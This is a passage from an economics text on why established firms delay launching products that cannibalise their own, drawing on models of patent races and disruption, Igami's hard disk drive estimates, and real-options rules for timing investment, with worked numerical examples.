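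Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, concluded that lasting monopoly is much less of a concern than Gilbert and Newbery's analysis suggested. Gilbert and Newbery replied that her firms also choose their spending at the same time, whereas their incumbent could commit first. They built an example without uncertainty in which the entrant is more likely to win. Vickers judged that both uncertainty and the timing of commitment matter. Uncertainty does give the incumbent an incentive to prolong its old profit, but an incumbent that can commit early and credibly might still preempt the entrant.

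### New products instead of cheaper methods

A firm that finds a cheaper production method drops the old one. A firm that launches a new product can keep selling the old one and set both prices, while an entrant sets only its own. Chen and Schwartz call the incumbent's loss on the old product the diversion effect. Their coordination effect is how much more the incumbent would earn on the new product than an entrant would. A secure incumbent gains more from the new product than an entrant if the coordination effect is larger than the diversion effect.

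An example shows how large both can be. Suppose 100 customers each buy one unit or none. The most they would pay for a full-featured product is spread evenly between 300 and 400, and each would pay 60% as much for a plain version. The full version costs 150 per unit to make, and the plain one costs 10. An incumbent selling only the full version maximizes its profit by charging 300, which every customer will pay, and earns 15,000.

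The incumbent then adds the plain version at 180 and raises the price of the full one to 330. Now 75 customers buy the plain version and 25 stay with the full one. Profit on the full version falls from 15,000 to 4,500, a diversion effect of 10,500, but the plain version brings in 12,750, so the incumbent gains 2,250. If an entrant had launched the plain version instead, competition would have driven prices down to 170 for the full version and 30 for the plain one, and the entrant would have earned only 1,000. The coordination effect is the difference between 12,750 and 1,000, which is 11,750. The incumbent gains more than the entrant would, which reverses Arrow's ranking even though nobody is threatening the incumbent.

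If the same two products arrive in the opposite order, the incumbent starts by selling the plain version to everyone at 180 and earns 17,000. Adding the full version raises its profit to 17,250, a gain of 250, while an entrant with the full version would again earn 1,000.

| New product | Secure incumbent's gain | Entrant's gain against the incumbent | Entrant's gain if many firms sell the old product |
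|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 2,250 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Full version | 250 | 1,000 | 250 |

The formulas behind these gains come from *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation* (Moresi and Schwartz, 2023), which traces the difference to the price of the old product. When the plain version is new, the incumbent can charge more for the full one, because customers who refuse the higher price will switch to the firm's plain version. When the full version is new, the plain one is still the cheapest product on sale. Some customers would buy nothing if its price rose, so the incumbent leaves it at 180.

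The top row depends on every customer buying something. If some buy nothing and tastes are evenly spread, the secure incumbent gains only as much from a plainer product as an entrant facing many competing sellers, and less than an entrant facing the incumbent. The ranking also changes when customers disagree about which product is better. Chen and Schwartz place the two products at opposite ends of a line, with customers spread between them according to taste. In this model, a secure incumbent gains more than an entrant from the new product if that product is the stronger of the two, and less if it is the weaker.

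The coordination effect arises only if people still want the old product. If the successor makes the old product worthless, the firm has no old price to raise, and Arrow's drastic case applies. The effect matters most to an incumbent that will sell both products for years.

A threat of entry still gives the incumbent an extra reason to innovate. If an entrant launches the second product, in either order, the incumbent's profit falls to 1,000. Keeping the entrant out is therefore worth 17,250 − 1,000 = 16,250 to the incumbent, about sixteen times what entry is worth to the entrant.

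### Developing the successor and holding it back

Conner (1988), in *Strategies for product cannibalism*, models a market leader in a patent race where success is random. The leader can develop a product that would supersede its own bestseller, then shelve it until a rival successfully challenges the bestseller. Conner finds that a leader following this strategy may spend more on research than its challengers. Shelving removes the leader's reason to go slowly in Reinganum's model, because its own success no longer ends its old profit.

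The example firm earns 100 a year from the old product and could spend 300 on a successor that earns 80. To see what shelving is worth, suppose a rival will arrive in exactly five years and end the old profit at once.

- If the firm launches the successor now, it gets 500, as before.
- If it builds the successor now and shelves it for five years, it earns 100 a year for those years, worth 379 today, and then 80 a year, worth 497 today. After the cost of 300, it gets 576.
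- If it never builds the successor, it gets 379.

Shelving is worth 76 more than launching at once, which is the present value of earning 100 instead of 80 a year for five years. But this assumes that the firm can launch the moment the rival does and still earn the full 80. If coming second cuts the successor's profit below about 68 a year, launching at once is better. If it cuts the profit to 40, shelving is worth only 327, and the firm would have done better not to build the successor at all. The firm also can't learn from real customers while the successor is shelved, which is likely to increase the disadvantage of coming second.

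So holding back suits markets where the leader can foresee a challenge and still keep its customers. Drug companies are a plausible example because they know when their patents expire. *Competition, Cannibalization, and New Product Introductions* finds that they often delay new launches until the threat of generic copies has reduced the sales of existing drugs they would lose by launching. Holding back is dangerous where the first firm to launch gains a lasting hold on its users.

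### Launching first, even at a loss

Nault and Vandenbosch (1996), in *Eating Your Own Lunch*, model when an incumbent or an entrant will launch the next generation of a product if whoever launches first becomes the leader. In their model, unless the entrant has lower launch costs, the incumbent always launches first, even if it loses money at the margin by doing so.

Suppose an incumbent earns 100 a year. If it leads in the next generation it will earn 90 a year, and if it follows it will earn 20. An entrant will earn 60 a year if it leads and nothing if it follows. At a 10% discount rate, leading instead of following is worth 700 to the incumbent and 600 to the entrant. Launching is very expensive today, but the cost falls every year. The entrant will launch as soon as the cost reaches 600, so the incumbent launches just before that. It pays 600 for a position worth 900, a net value of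 300. That is 700 less than its old product would have been worth if nobody had launched, but more than the 200 it would have had if the entrant had led.

Nault and Vandenbosch also find that whether the incumbent loses money in this way does not depend on the size of its investment costs. The example suggests why. If the technology started out more expensive, its cost would take longer to fall to 600, and the incumbent would launch later but at the same cost. The entrant's potential gain is what forces the incumbent to launch at a loss. An expensive successor therefore gives a leader more time but does not protect it from this pressure.

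In their follow-up article, *Disruptive Technologies*, Nault and Vandenbosch (2000) define the incumbent as the firm with the largest gap between the value of launching first and the value of being second. If its costs equal its rivals', that firm is bound to win, so its advantage follows from the definition. The firm with the largest profit from the old product may not have the largest gap, because a leader whose old customers would stay loyal for years after a rival's launch has less to lose by coming second.

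The 1996 model also had trouble explaining why entrants so often lead. The follow-up therefore lets the firms choose between two next-generation products. One extends the old product, and the other, the disruption, uses a different technology and earns more. Each firm can launch one of the two more cheaply than its rival can. An entrant can then overtake the incumbent, but only if its cost advantage is in the disruption. This can happen even if the advantage is moderate and the entrant has to launch at a loss at the margin. In the example above, if the entrant could launch for 150 less than the incumbent, it would be ready to launch when the incumbent's cost was still 750, which is more than the 700 the incumbent would be willing to pay.

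Nault and Vandenbosch illustrate this with AT&T, which led the American market for wired telephone handsets, was developing cellular technology, and had the money to buy whatever skills it lacked. Motorola's experience in wireless communications gave it only a slight advantage, yet it took the lead in cellular phones, while AT&T stayed ahead in wired handsets. They attribute Motorola's lead to that slight advantage combined with the large profits available to whoever came first. The case fits their model but does not test it, since the outcome would have been the same if AT&T had simply been slow or made a mistake. It does suggest that, before deciding to preempt, a leader can estimate how much more than the best-placed entrant it would have to spend to launch the successor, as opposed to the next version of its current product.

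## How much cannibalisation delays incumbents: the hard disk evidence

The replacement effect slows an incumbent down and the threat of entry speeds it up, but theory alone doesn't determine which is stronger in a given market. The best measurements come from hard disk drive makers. Clayton Christensen studied the same industry and offered another explanation, in which incumbents fall behind even when a successor would be profitable. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he compares disk drives to the fruit flies that geneticists study for their short generations, since a new size of drive appeared every few years.

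### Why good managers may miss a successor

In Christensen's account, the successor starts out worse than the old product on the measure the incumbent's best customers care about most. It is usually cheaper, simpler or more convenient, so it sells at the low end of the market or to people who never bought the old product. The incumbent asks its best customers, who do not want it. Its budget process favours projects with large sales and high margins, so the money and engineers go to improving the old product. The successor then improves until it is good enough for the best customers too.

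A successor can meet customers' needs long before it is as good as the old product. Suppose customers need a performance of 60, and this need grows by 10% a year. The old product scores 100 and improves by 20% a year. The successor scores 30 and improves by 40% a year. It meets customers' needs in the third year but does not overtake the old product until the eighth. An incumbent that compares only the two products will think it has five more years than it does.

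The replacement effect can hold back even managers who foresee everything correctly. In Christensen's account, the firm's own sensible routines kept it from building a successor that could have earned it more. His account also predicts that the firm will quickly release the improvements its customers ask for, even though each new model replaces the last, whereas the replacement effect would slow those improvements too.

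### The drive makers in Igami's data

Igami compiled 1,378 yearly records of drive makers for 1977 to 1999 from DISK/TREND Reports, a trade publication. Drives shrank from 14 inches to 2.5 inches over this period. Only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants. In his 2011 draft, an incumbent was half as likely as an entrant to start shipping the new size in a given year, after controlling for region, type of firm and number of rivals. The real difference may be larger, because Igami counted every eventual entrant as undecided from the moment the industry settled on the new size, which makes entrants look slower than they were.

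For his main estimates, he chose the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, which gave him 259 yearly records. Both sizes went into desktop computers and so competed directly, while the other sizes mostly served different kinds of machine. He worked in three steps:

1. He used prices and sales to estimate demand, including how readily buyers would swap one size for the other. This determines how many old sales an incumbent loses by launching the new drive.
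2. He inferred production costs from prices, on the assumption that firms compete by choosing how much to produce. He could then calculate what each type of firm would earn in a year, given any number of rivals.
3. He used these profits in a dynamic game, in which firms look ahead and take account of what their rivals will do, to estimate the sunk cost of adopting the new drive.

In the game, a firm that makes only the old drive can quit, carry on or pay to add the new one. A potential entrant can enter or give up. Each firm also has some private variation in its costs, so similar firms may choose differently. Igami solved the game backwards from 1998, when the old drive had all but disappeared. For a firm making only the old drive, the chance of adopting the new one in a given year is

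chance of adopting = e^(B − K) ÷ (e^X + e^S + e^(B − K))

*B* is the value today of making both drives from next year, *S* is the value of carrying on with the old one, *X* is what the firm would receive for quitting, and *K* is the cost of adopting. Nobody records *K*, but it can be inferred from the firms' choices. The chance of adopting divided by the chance of carrying on is e^(B − S − K). If *B* exceeds *S* by 1 and one firm adopts for every four that carry on, this ratio is 1/4, so B − S − K is −1.39 and *K* is 2.39. Igami searched for the costs that made all the choices in his data most likely.

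### Removing one motive at a time

With the costs estimated, Igami could rerun the industry's history without one of the motives. He measured the gap as the difference between the share of entrants and the share of incumbents that had adopted by each date, averaged over the first half of the period. The 2013 draft of Igami's paper gives these results:

| Simulation | Gap in percentage points | Change from baseline |
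|---|---|---|
| All motives present | 10.32 | – |
| No cannibalisation | 5.27 | −49% |
| No preemption | 16.45 | +59% |
| Same adoption cost for incumbents and entrants | 51.73 | +401% |

To remove cannibalisation, he modelled each incumbent as two independent firms. One made old drives, and the other decided whether to make new ones without considering sales of old drives. In this scenario, about as many of the new-drive firms as entrants produced 3.5-inch drives in the 1990s.

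Igami's published 2017 version attributes at least 57% of the gap to cannibalisation, compared with at least 51% in both drafts. In the 2013 draft, however, removing cannibalisation shrinks the gap by only 49%, and 51% appears to be the share that remains (5.27 ÷ 10.32). Igami also changed the model before publication, so that firms move in a set order each year instead of all at once. "About half, or somewhat more" is a fair summary of all three versions.

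Cannibalisation widens the gap, while preemption and the incumbents' lower costs narrow it, so the changes in the table do not add up to 100%, and we cannot conclude that something else causes the other 43%. Part of that 43% may also come from the model's assumption that potential entrants must enter at once or give up, while the new-drive half of a split incumbent can wait.

Preemption clearly mattered too. In the 2013 draft, the estimated yearly chance that an incumbent would adopt peaked at 37% in 1988, just before demand took off, then fell to about 1%. By then about a dozen firms were already making the new drive, so adopting was no longer worthwhile. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, reports that in the published version 38% fewer incumbents eventually adopt if they ignore their effect on entrants. It cautions that this simulation is difficult because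 it gives firms false beliefs about their rivals, and some firms might not have entered had they known the truth. The cannibalisation result does not have this weakness.

### Lower costs and later adoption

Igami found that adopting the new drive cost incumbents less than entrants, so high adoption costs don't explain why incumbents lagged. The 2013 draft estimates the cost at 1.99 for an incumbent and 4.60 for an entrant, on the same scale. Incumbents already had engineers, factories and customers. When Igami set the cost at 3.30 for both, hardly any incumbents adopted and the adoption gap between the two groups grew fivefold. The published estimates of the cost run from $0.6 billion to $1.6 billion, similar to the yearly research budget of a specialised drive maker such as Seagate.

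An entrant's cost of 4.60 includes the cost of getting into the industry, and the entrant could recover about 4.00 of the total by leaving. Igami is inclined to treat only the remaining 0.60 as the cost of innovating, in which case entrants may have been better than incumbents at innovating. The 2013 draft has no standard errors for these costs, so their precision is hard to judge.

The result makes Christensen's explanation less necessary but does not refute it. Firms in the model maximise profit and foresee demand and production costs perfectly. If real managers listened too closely to their best customers, this could appear in the model only as a higher adoption cost. The estimate therefore combines any such handicap with the incumbents' advantages, and implies that the advantages were larger. The model also treats all firms of the same type as identical, so it cannot show whether the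 market leader behaved differently from a minor producer. None of the 11 initial incumbents was a monopolist, and a firm that dominates its market has more to lose by cannibalising its product than they did.

Adopting late was better for the firms themselves than never adopting. Every firm that made only 5.25-inch drives had gone by 1998. Of the seven incumbents making both sizes at that group's peak, four remained in 1998, compared with three of the ten entrants making only 3.5-inch drives at their group's peak. These numbers are tiny, but they don't support the idea that incumbents fail even if they switch. Being first did not guarantee survival either. The Scottish firm Rodime was the first to produce 3.5-inch drives in volume, in 1983, but in 1991 it announced that it would file for bankruptcy and stop making them.

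In other industries, a firm's own old product can give it a reason to innovate. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* describes Goettler and Gordon's 2011 study of Intel and AMD, which make processors for personal computers. Processors hardly wear out, so Intel has to persuade existing owners to upgrade. In a simulation without AMD, Intel's research spending more than doubled and the best processors improved slightly faster, at 62.4% instead of 59.9%, though prices rose by 70%. The result would reverse if most buyers were new to the market. Making an old product obsolete loses a firm little if it has already collected its profit from that product, but a lot if the product still earns money every year.

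### Whether incumbents innovate less in other industries

Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, tested the common belief that established firms rarely produce radical innovations. They started from 49 categories of household durables and office products and searched more than 250 books and 500 articles to find the firm that first sold each major innovation since 1850. They found reliable data for 64 innovations. Three experts scored each one on how new its technology was and how much more it offered customers, and 53 qualified as radical.

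Incumbents, meaning any firms that made or sold the previous generation of product, were first with 47% of the 53 radical innovations. Their share was 27% before the Second World War and 74% after it, but the post-war figure rests on a small sample (17 of 23 innovations). Firms with more than 2,500 employees introduced 42% of the radical innovations, although they never made up more than 0.25% of American manufacturing firms.

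This seems to contradict the disk drive evidence, but Chandy and Tellis recorded who was first, whereas Igami measured how quickly a typical incumbent moved. If one of 11 incumbents leads and the other ten wait, the first method shows a success for incumbents and the second shows a delay. Chandy and Tellis also chose categories that were selling more than a million units in 1994, so they missed successors that failed, including any that incumbents launched at great cost.

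Their definition of an incumbent is also broad. They count the plain-paper copier as an incumbent's innovation because Haloid, later renamed Xerox, already made photographic copiers. Haloid was a medium-sized firm that earned $138,000 in 1947 and put $25,000 into the new technology, which larger incumbents, including Kodak, had turned down. This fits the replacement effect rather well, since Haloid had much less existing profit to protect than the larger firms did.

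*How Destructive is Innovation?* uses records of all private non-farm American businesses from 1983 to 2013, and concludes that most productivity growth came from incumbents, largely through improvements to their own products. This is consistent with Christensen's account, in which incumbents are good at steady improvement.

Managers' expectations may matter as much as their firm's profits. In a working paper for the Marketing Science Institute, Chandy and co-authors found that dominant firms are more likely to pursue a radical innovation if they fear that it will make their existing technology obsolete. They advise anyone trying to steer such a firm towards a new technology to talk about obsolescence rather than how the technology could enhance the current product. They also advise smaller rivals not to mention obsolescence in public, since this may prompt the leader to act. In the terms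 used earlier, fear lowers managers' estimate of the baseline, which improves the decision only if their earlier estimate was too high.

### How well Christensen's cases fit his theory

The review mentioned earlier, in which only a handful of 77 cases fitted the theory, is by King and Baatartogtokh (2015). They took the cases from two of Christensen's books, and their article in MIT Sloan Management Review gives the experts' verdicts on each element:

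| Element of the theory | Cases that fit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their product | 53 | 69% |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 | 22% |
| Incumbents were able to respond but failed to | 47 | 61% |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

If the four elements were unrelated, about four or five of the 77 cases would have had all of them by chance. Seven did, which is not much more. Christensen had also picked the cases himself to illustrate his theory, which should have favoured it.

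The second element is the weakest. In the earlier example, the successor won customers in the third year because they needed only 60 when the old product offered 100. If they had needed 100, and their needs had grown as fast as the old product improved, the successor could not have won them until the eighth year. An incumbent can check this by asking whether customers would pay for further improvement in the old product. If they would, Christensen's mechanism is probably not the main threat, though a successor may still win on price.

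The theory has also led to wrong forecasts. Christensen and Joseph Bower warned that drive makers were ignoring the 1.8-inch drive just as their predecessors had ignored earlier sizes. When Gary Marks, an executive at Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed, they replied that he was making the mistake they had warned about. But Marks was right, and by 2015 the 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry and nobody was making 1.8-inch ones.

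Christensen responded to the lack of statistical support by arguing that statistical studies use blunt measures and that careful study of cases confirms the theory, which is why King and Baatartogtokh examined the cases. He also complained that people stretched the word "disruption" to justify whatever they already wanted to do. *Disruptive Innovation* (2018), which he co-wrote, repeats that popular writers apply the term to any new threat, while researchers have made too little use of the theory itself. The complaint is fair, but it does not explain why cases from his own books fit the theory so poorly. A firm's customers and budget process plainly can turn it away from a successor that would be profitable, but the appearance of a successor is not enough to show that this is happening.

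### What the leader already owns, and what it buys

An incumbent may also invest heavily and still choose the wrong successor. *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* (Wu, Wan and Levinthal, 2014) models the role of assets such as dealers, brands and service networks, which help a firm sell whatever it makes. These assets make a new technology more valuable to the incumbent, but they also push the firm towards the version that uses them most.

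Suppose a newcomer could earn 200 from a version of the successor sold through dealers and 400 from a version sold directly to customers. An incumbent's dealers add 300 to the first version and nothing to the second, so the incumbent prefers the first, which earns it 500 rather than 400. If customers later stop using dealers, it is left with the version worth 200. Its research budget would have looked large throughout, so spending on the successor is a poor measure of whether a leader has really switched.

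Incumbents can also buy a successor and stop work on it. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects, including those whose companies were bought. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug that treated the same kind of disease in the same way. Overlapping projects were about 23% less likely to continue in development than other acquired projects. The effect was stronger when the buyer faced little competition or its patent had a long time left, which is when it had the most existing profit to lose. They estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were made to kill a project.

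This is some of the clearest evidence for the replacement effect outside the disk drive industry, because the buyer already owns the successor and only has to decide whether to finish it. It also shows that the effect can be modest, since buyers still developed many overlapping projects and the great majority of acquisitions were not of this kind. Drug patents also make shelving a successor safer than it would be in most markets.

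### A separate unit

Christensen recommends giving the successor product to a separate organisation that has its own customers and budget and is small enough for modest early sales to matter. The parent company's best customers then have no say in the project, and it does not have to compete with the old product for engineers.

This deals with the problem he described but not with the replacement effect, because cannibalisation is a real cost to the owner. If the example firm judges a separate unit only by the unit's own profit, the successor is worth 500 and the unit will always want to launch. Launching is right if the old profit would shrink by 25% a year anyway, but it costs the firm 500 if the old profit would have lasted for ever. If headquarters instead charges the unit the full 1,000 that the old product would be worth if it never declined, the unit will never launch, however fast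 the old profit is disappearing.

A sensible rule is to charge the unit for the baseline, which is worth 286 if the decay rate is 25%. Headquarters should set that figure, not the managers of either product. The unit can then run its own hiring, pricing and development without justifying its existence at every budget meeting.

Igami's simulation is the best evidence that separation speeds up adoption, but he split each incumbent into two firms that made decisions independently. A division is much less separate if its parent can still veto a launch to protect old sales. The simulation therefore supports separate units as a way to move quickly, but it doesn't show whether they increase the parent's profit, since two independent firms would compete with each other.

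The other evidence comes from company histories. The Japanese watchmaker Hattori-Seiko told two of its divisions what products it expected to need, and each developed prototypes with its own research, design and manufacturing. This led to the first analogue quartz watch in 1969, when the company was already a dominant maker of mechanical watches. Chandy and Tellis suggest that independent divisions like these, which became common in large American companies by the mid-1950s, may explain why incumbents did so much better after the war. They call this explanation exploratory because they had no precise measure of how independent the units were. They also give a counterexample, Xerox, whose Palo Alto Research Center was free to invent but produced many inventions that the company failed to sell because nobody had the job of taking them to market.

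Some incumbents could not have used a separate unit. In 30 of the 77 cases that King and Baatartogtokh examined, the experts doubted that the incumbent could have responded. American law schools, for example, risk losing their accreditation if they teach too many hours online, and regulation restricted American airlines from competing on price until 1978.

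## What waiting is worth

The drive makers in Igami's model know how demand and costs will develop, so uncertainty gives them no reason to delay. Real incumbents can't tell how much a successor will be worth, but they learn a little more each year, and they usually can't recover their money if they build it and turn out to be wrong. A firm in this position may do better to postpone a project even if its net present value is already positive. Economists call the right to invest later, without any obligation to do so, a real option. So far the example firm has had to build its successor immediately or never, but from here on it can choose the date, so it has a real option.

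### Why a profitable project can be worth postponing

Suppose an entrant can spend 300 on a successor that will earn 40 this year and then, with equal chances, either 60 or 20 a year forever. The entrant will know which by the end of the year, whether or not it has built the successor. At a discount rate of 10%, the successor is worth (40 + ½ × 600 + ½ × 200) ÷ 1.10 = 400 if built today, so its net present value is 100. If the entrant waits and builds only if profits will be 60 a year, it has a one-in-two chance of paying 300 for profits worth 600. Waiting is therefore worth ½ × 300 ÷ 1.10 = 136 today, which is 36 more than building at once.

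Kwon lists three conditions for this, which he takes from the economist Avinash Dixit. The firm cannot undo the investment, the uncertainty clears up gradually, and the firm can postpone. Waiting stops being the better choice if any one of them fails:

- If the entrant could get its 300 back after a year, building now would be worth 145.
- If the entrant would learn nothing during the year, waiting would be worth only 100 ÷ 1.10 = 91.
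- If it had to build now or never, it would build and take the 100.

### How far the value must exceed the cost

In practice, news keeps arriving for years, and the firm needs a rule for when to stop waiting. *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, by McDonald and Siegel (1982), gives the standard rule, and Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* builds on the same model. In the model, a firm can pay a fixed cost, once and at any time, for a project whose value moves at random. Each year the value changes by some average percentage, plus or minus a random percentage. The typical size of the random part is the volatility, and its square is the variance. The firm always knows what the project would be worth if built that day, but not what it will be worth later.

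Waiting costs the firm the income the project would have earned. The payout rate is this annual income as a share of the project's value. The example firm's successor earns 80 a year and is worth 800, so its payout rate is 10%.

The firm's plan is to wait until the value reaches some trigger level and then build. If *V* is the value today, *F* the cost and *C* the trigger, the plan is worth

(C − F) × (V ÷ C)^b

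The first part is the firm's gain on the day it builds. The second is what one unit of money, to be paid on that day, is worth now. It is less than 1 because the day may be far off and may never come. The number *b* depends on the discount rate, the payout rate and the volatility, and it is 2 in this example. If the successor costs 300 and is worth exactly 300 today, its net present value is zero, yet the right to build it later is worth something at every trigger above 300:

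| Trigger | Gain when the firm builds | Value today of 1 paid then | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 0.56 | 56 |
| 500 | 200 | 0.36 | 72 |
| 600 | 300 | 0.25 | 75 |
| 700 | 400 | 0.18 | 73 |
| 900 | 600 | 0.11 | 67 |

The best trigger is 600, which is twice the cost. A higher trigger brings a larger gain, but the firm waits longer for it and is less likely to get it. The algebra gives the same answer for any *b* above 1:

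invest when value ≥ b ÷ (b − 1) × cost

To find *b*, let *r* be the discount rate, δ the payout rate and σ the volatility. Then

b = ½ − (r − δ) ÷ σ² + √[((r − δ) ÷ σ² − ½)² + 2r ÷ σ²]

This formula comes from the requirement that the project's value raised to the power *b* grow on average at the discount rate. For example, if the discount rate and the payout rate are both 10%, the project's value has no upward or downward trend. If the variance is also 0.1, the volatility is about 32%, so in a typical year the value rises or falls by about 32%. The average of 1.316² and 0.684² is 1.10, so the square of the value grows on average by 10% a year. This equals the discount rate, so *b* is 2 and the firm waits until the project is worth twice its cost.

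McDonald and Siegel's own example, with a discount rate of 2%, a variance of 0.02 and no trend in value, also gives a multiple of 2. In the published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986) conclude that, for reasonable parameter values, it is best to wait until benefits are twice the cost.

The multiple depends heavily on the payout rate. With the discount rate and variance from the example, a payout rate of 20% lowers the multiple from 2 to about 1.4, because each year of waiting forgoes more profit. A payout rate of 5% raises it to about 3.4. A transformative successor often earns little at first and gets most of its value from profit many years away, so the formula favors a long wait. Waiting that long makes sense only if the firm can still collect the distant profit afterward, and a rival who moves first may take it.

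### What the incumbent gives up

McDonald and Siegel open with the example of a government that plans a canal through Everglades National Park. The cost of the canal includes both the money to dig it and the lost value of the park for recreation. Similarly, an incumbent that replaces its product should count the old product's lost profit as a cost. If the example firm's profit of 100 a year would have lasted forever, switching costs it 300 in cash and 1,000 in lost profit, or 1,300 in total. At a multiple of 2, the firm should wait until the successor is worth 2,600.

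An entrant needs a value of only 600, so it would build the 800 successor at once. The thresholds change with volatility as follows:

| Volatility | b | Multiple | Entrant builds at | Incumbent switches at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1.00 | 300 | 1,300 |
| 20% | 2.79 | 1.56 | 467 | 2,026 |
| 32% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 600 | 2,600 |
| 40% | 1.72 | 2.38 | 714 | 3,094 |

Uncertainty strengthens the replacement effect. Without volatility, the incumbent needs a successor worth 1,000 more than the entrant does, which equals the old profit it would lose. At a volatility of 32%, the gap is 2,000, because the multiple applies to the lost profit as well as to the construction cost.

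While it waits, the incumbent also owns the right to switch later. Its successor is worth 800, so switching today would lose it 500, but the right to switch if that value reaches 2,600 is worth (2,600 − 1,300) × (800 ÷ 2,600)² = 123. Because the successor's value has no trend, its expected value stays at 800, and in the long run the actual value either reaches 2,600 or falls towards zero. The chance of reaching 2,600 is therefore 800 ÷ 2,600, or about 31%. So an incumbent that follows the rule correctly will probably never switch, and outsiders will then be unable to tell it from a firm that would not switch at any value.

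More uncertainty does not always justify more waiting. McDonald and Siegel note that if the project's value tends to rise and fall with the stock market, higher volatility also leads investors to demand a higher return, which can reduce the value of the option. They also consider the risk that the project's value suddenly drops to zero, for instance because someone brings out a better version. This risk acts like a higher discount rate and makes waiting less attractive.

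### When the old profit is already falling

The threshold of 2,600 assumes that the old product would earn 100 a year forever. If its profit decays by 10% a year, the remaining profit is worth 500, and the total cost of switching today is 800. The threshold is then between 1,600 and 2,600. It is more than double the 800 because doubling assumes a constant cost, whereas this one falls each year as the old profit fades, which is an extra reason to wait. It is below 2,600 because the firm earns less while it waits than it would if the old profit lasted.

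McDonald and Siegel give an exact rule for a cost that changes at a steady percentage rate. If building the successor were free and the firm gave up only the old product's decaying profit, the multiple would be about 2.8 and the threshold would be 1,390 instead of 1,000. With the fixed building cost of 300 included, the total cost no longer shrinks at a steady rate, so no simple multiple is exact. As the old profit disappears, the threshold falls towards the entrant's threshold of 600.

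Decay gives the firm a reason to wait even if nothing is uncertain. Suppose the successor will always cost 300 and always earn 80 a year. Putting off the switch for a year saves 30 in interest on the cost and keeps that year's old profit, but loses 80. The firm should therefore harvest until the old profit falls below 50 and then switch:

| Decay rate | Switch now | Never switch | Harvest, then switch | Years of harvesting |
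|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 667 | 713 | 14 |
| 10% | 500 | 500 | 634 | 7 |
| 25% | 500 | 286 | 571 | 3 |
| 50% | 500 | 167 | 545 | 1 |

The earlier comparison, in which the firm switched at once if the old profit decayed by 25% a year, included only the first two choices. Harvesting for three years and then switching beats both, but only if the successor's 80 a year is still available by then. Whatever is shrinking the old profit may be shrinking the successor's too.

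Random swings in the old profit add to the delay. In an extension of Kwon's model of a declining product, a firm that quits can move to a new technology worth a fixed amount. This raises the profit thresholds for quitting the old product and for investing in it by the discount rate times that amount. The example firm's successor is worth 500 after its cost, so both thresholds rise by 50. Without swings, a firm with no successor would quit when profit reached zero, so the example firm quits at 50, which matches the calculation above.

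Now consider an old profit that falls by 10 a year on average, with random yearly swings. Under Kwon's formula, leaving out the chance to improve the old product, the firm should switch when the old profit falls to about 45 if the swings are typically 10, 33 if they are 20 and 16 if they are 30. With larger swings, the firm holds on longer because profit might recover. But Kwon points out that the value of switching may depend on the old product's profit if both products serve the same market, and a successor normally does serve the same market. If the old profit is falling because customers prefer the new technology, the fall is a good sign for the new product, and the firm has less reason to hold on.

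Kwon's most surprising result is that more uncertainty can make a firm invest sooner in its old product. This happens when the improvement adds a lot to profit. The firm can still quit after investing, so it can lose only a limited amount if profit falls, while wider swings increase what it may gain. If the improvement adds little, more uncertainty makes the firm wait for a higher profit before investing, as the usual theory predicts. In his numerical example, the effect reverses when the improvement would be worth about 2.9 times its cost if it lasted forever. But the result is sensitive to the model's assumptions. When Hagspiel, Huisman and colleagues (2016), in *How to escape a declining market*, let a firm with a declining product choose how much capacity to build for a new one as well as when to build it, they find that higher uncertainty always delays investment.

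Other work asks what happens if the successor keeps improving while the old market shrinks. Hagspiel, Huisman and colleagues (2017), in *Disruptive Innovation in a Declining Market*, an unfinished draft, start with a firm that can adopt a new technology only once, and must stop selling the old product when it does. Better versions arrive at random dates, and the firm gets whichever version is newest when it adopts. Comparing adoption now with a short delay gives the lowest yearly profit at which the newest version is worth adopting:

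old profit + interest on the cost + (yearly chance of an improvement × extra yearly profit it brings ÷ discount rate)

Suppose an improvement has a 20% chance of arriving each year and would add 10 to the successor's yearly profit. The example firm should then adopt only if the successor earns at least 100 + 30 + 20 = 150 a year. If no improvement ever arrives, the successor keeps earning 80, and the firm adopts when the old product's yearly profit falls to 30. If that profit falls 10% a year, the firm adopts after about twelve years, compared with seven if it expected no improvements. So a firm may adopt a technology long after it came out, even if the technology hasn't changed.

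The draft's threshold is lower than this sum when the old profit decays. It comes from comparing adopting now with waiting for the next improvement, but a firm can also wait a year and then adopt even if no improvement has arrived. The draft's finding that uncertainty about the old profit doesn't change the threshold relies on the same comparison, so it is doubtful.

In the second part of the draft, the firm may keep the old product when it launches the new one. Each product then takes the same amount of profit from the other by lowering its price. Suppose the old product would earn 100 alone and the new one takes 30. The old product still earns 70 but reduces the new one's profit by 30, so keeping it is worth 40. If the new product takes 50, keeping the old one is worth nothing. The firm should therefore keep the old product if the new one would take less than half of its profit, and replace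 it if the new one would take more. Better technology takes more, so the firm keeps the old product alongside an early, modest successor but replaces it with a later, stronger one.

*Technology adoption in a declining market* (Hagspiel, Huisman and colleagues, 2020) confirms that a firm may innovate either because the new technology has become much better or because the old market has become much worse. It also finds that strong cannibalisation can create a range in which the firm does not launch the successor, because the successor would damage the old product too much to be sold beside it and is not yet good enough to replace it. The firm can innovate only once, so adding the successor now would prevent it from adopting a better version later. Within this range, an improvement in the successor can make the firm less willing to launch, because it brings full replacement closer.

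### Why only bad news counts

Bernanke (1980) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should make an irreversible investment only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability of soon learning that the investment was a mistake, times the expected size of that mistake.

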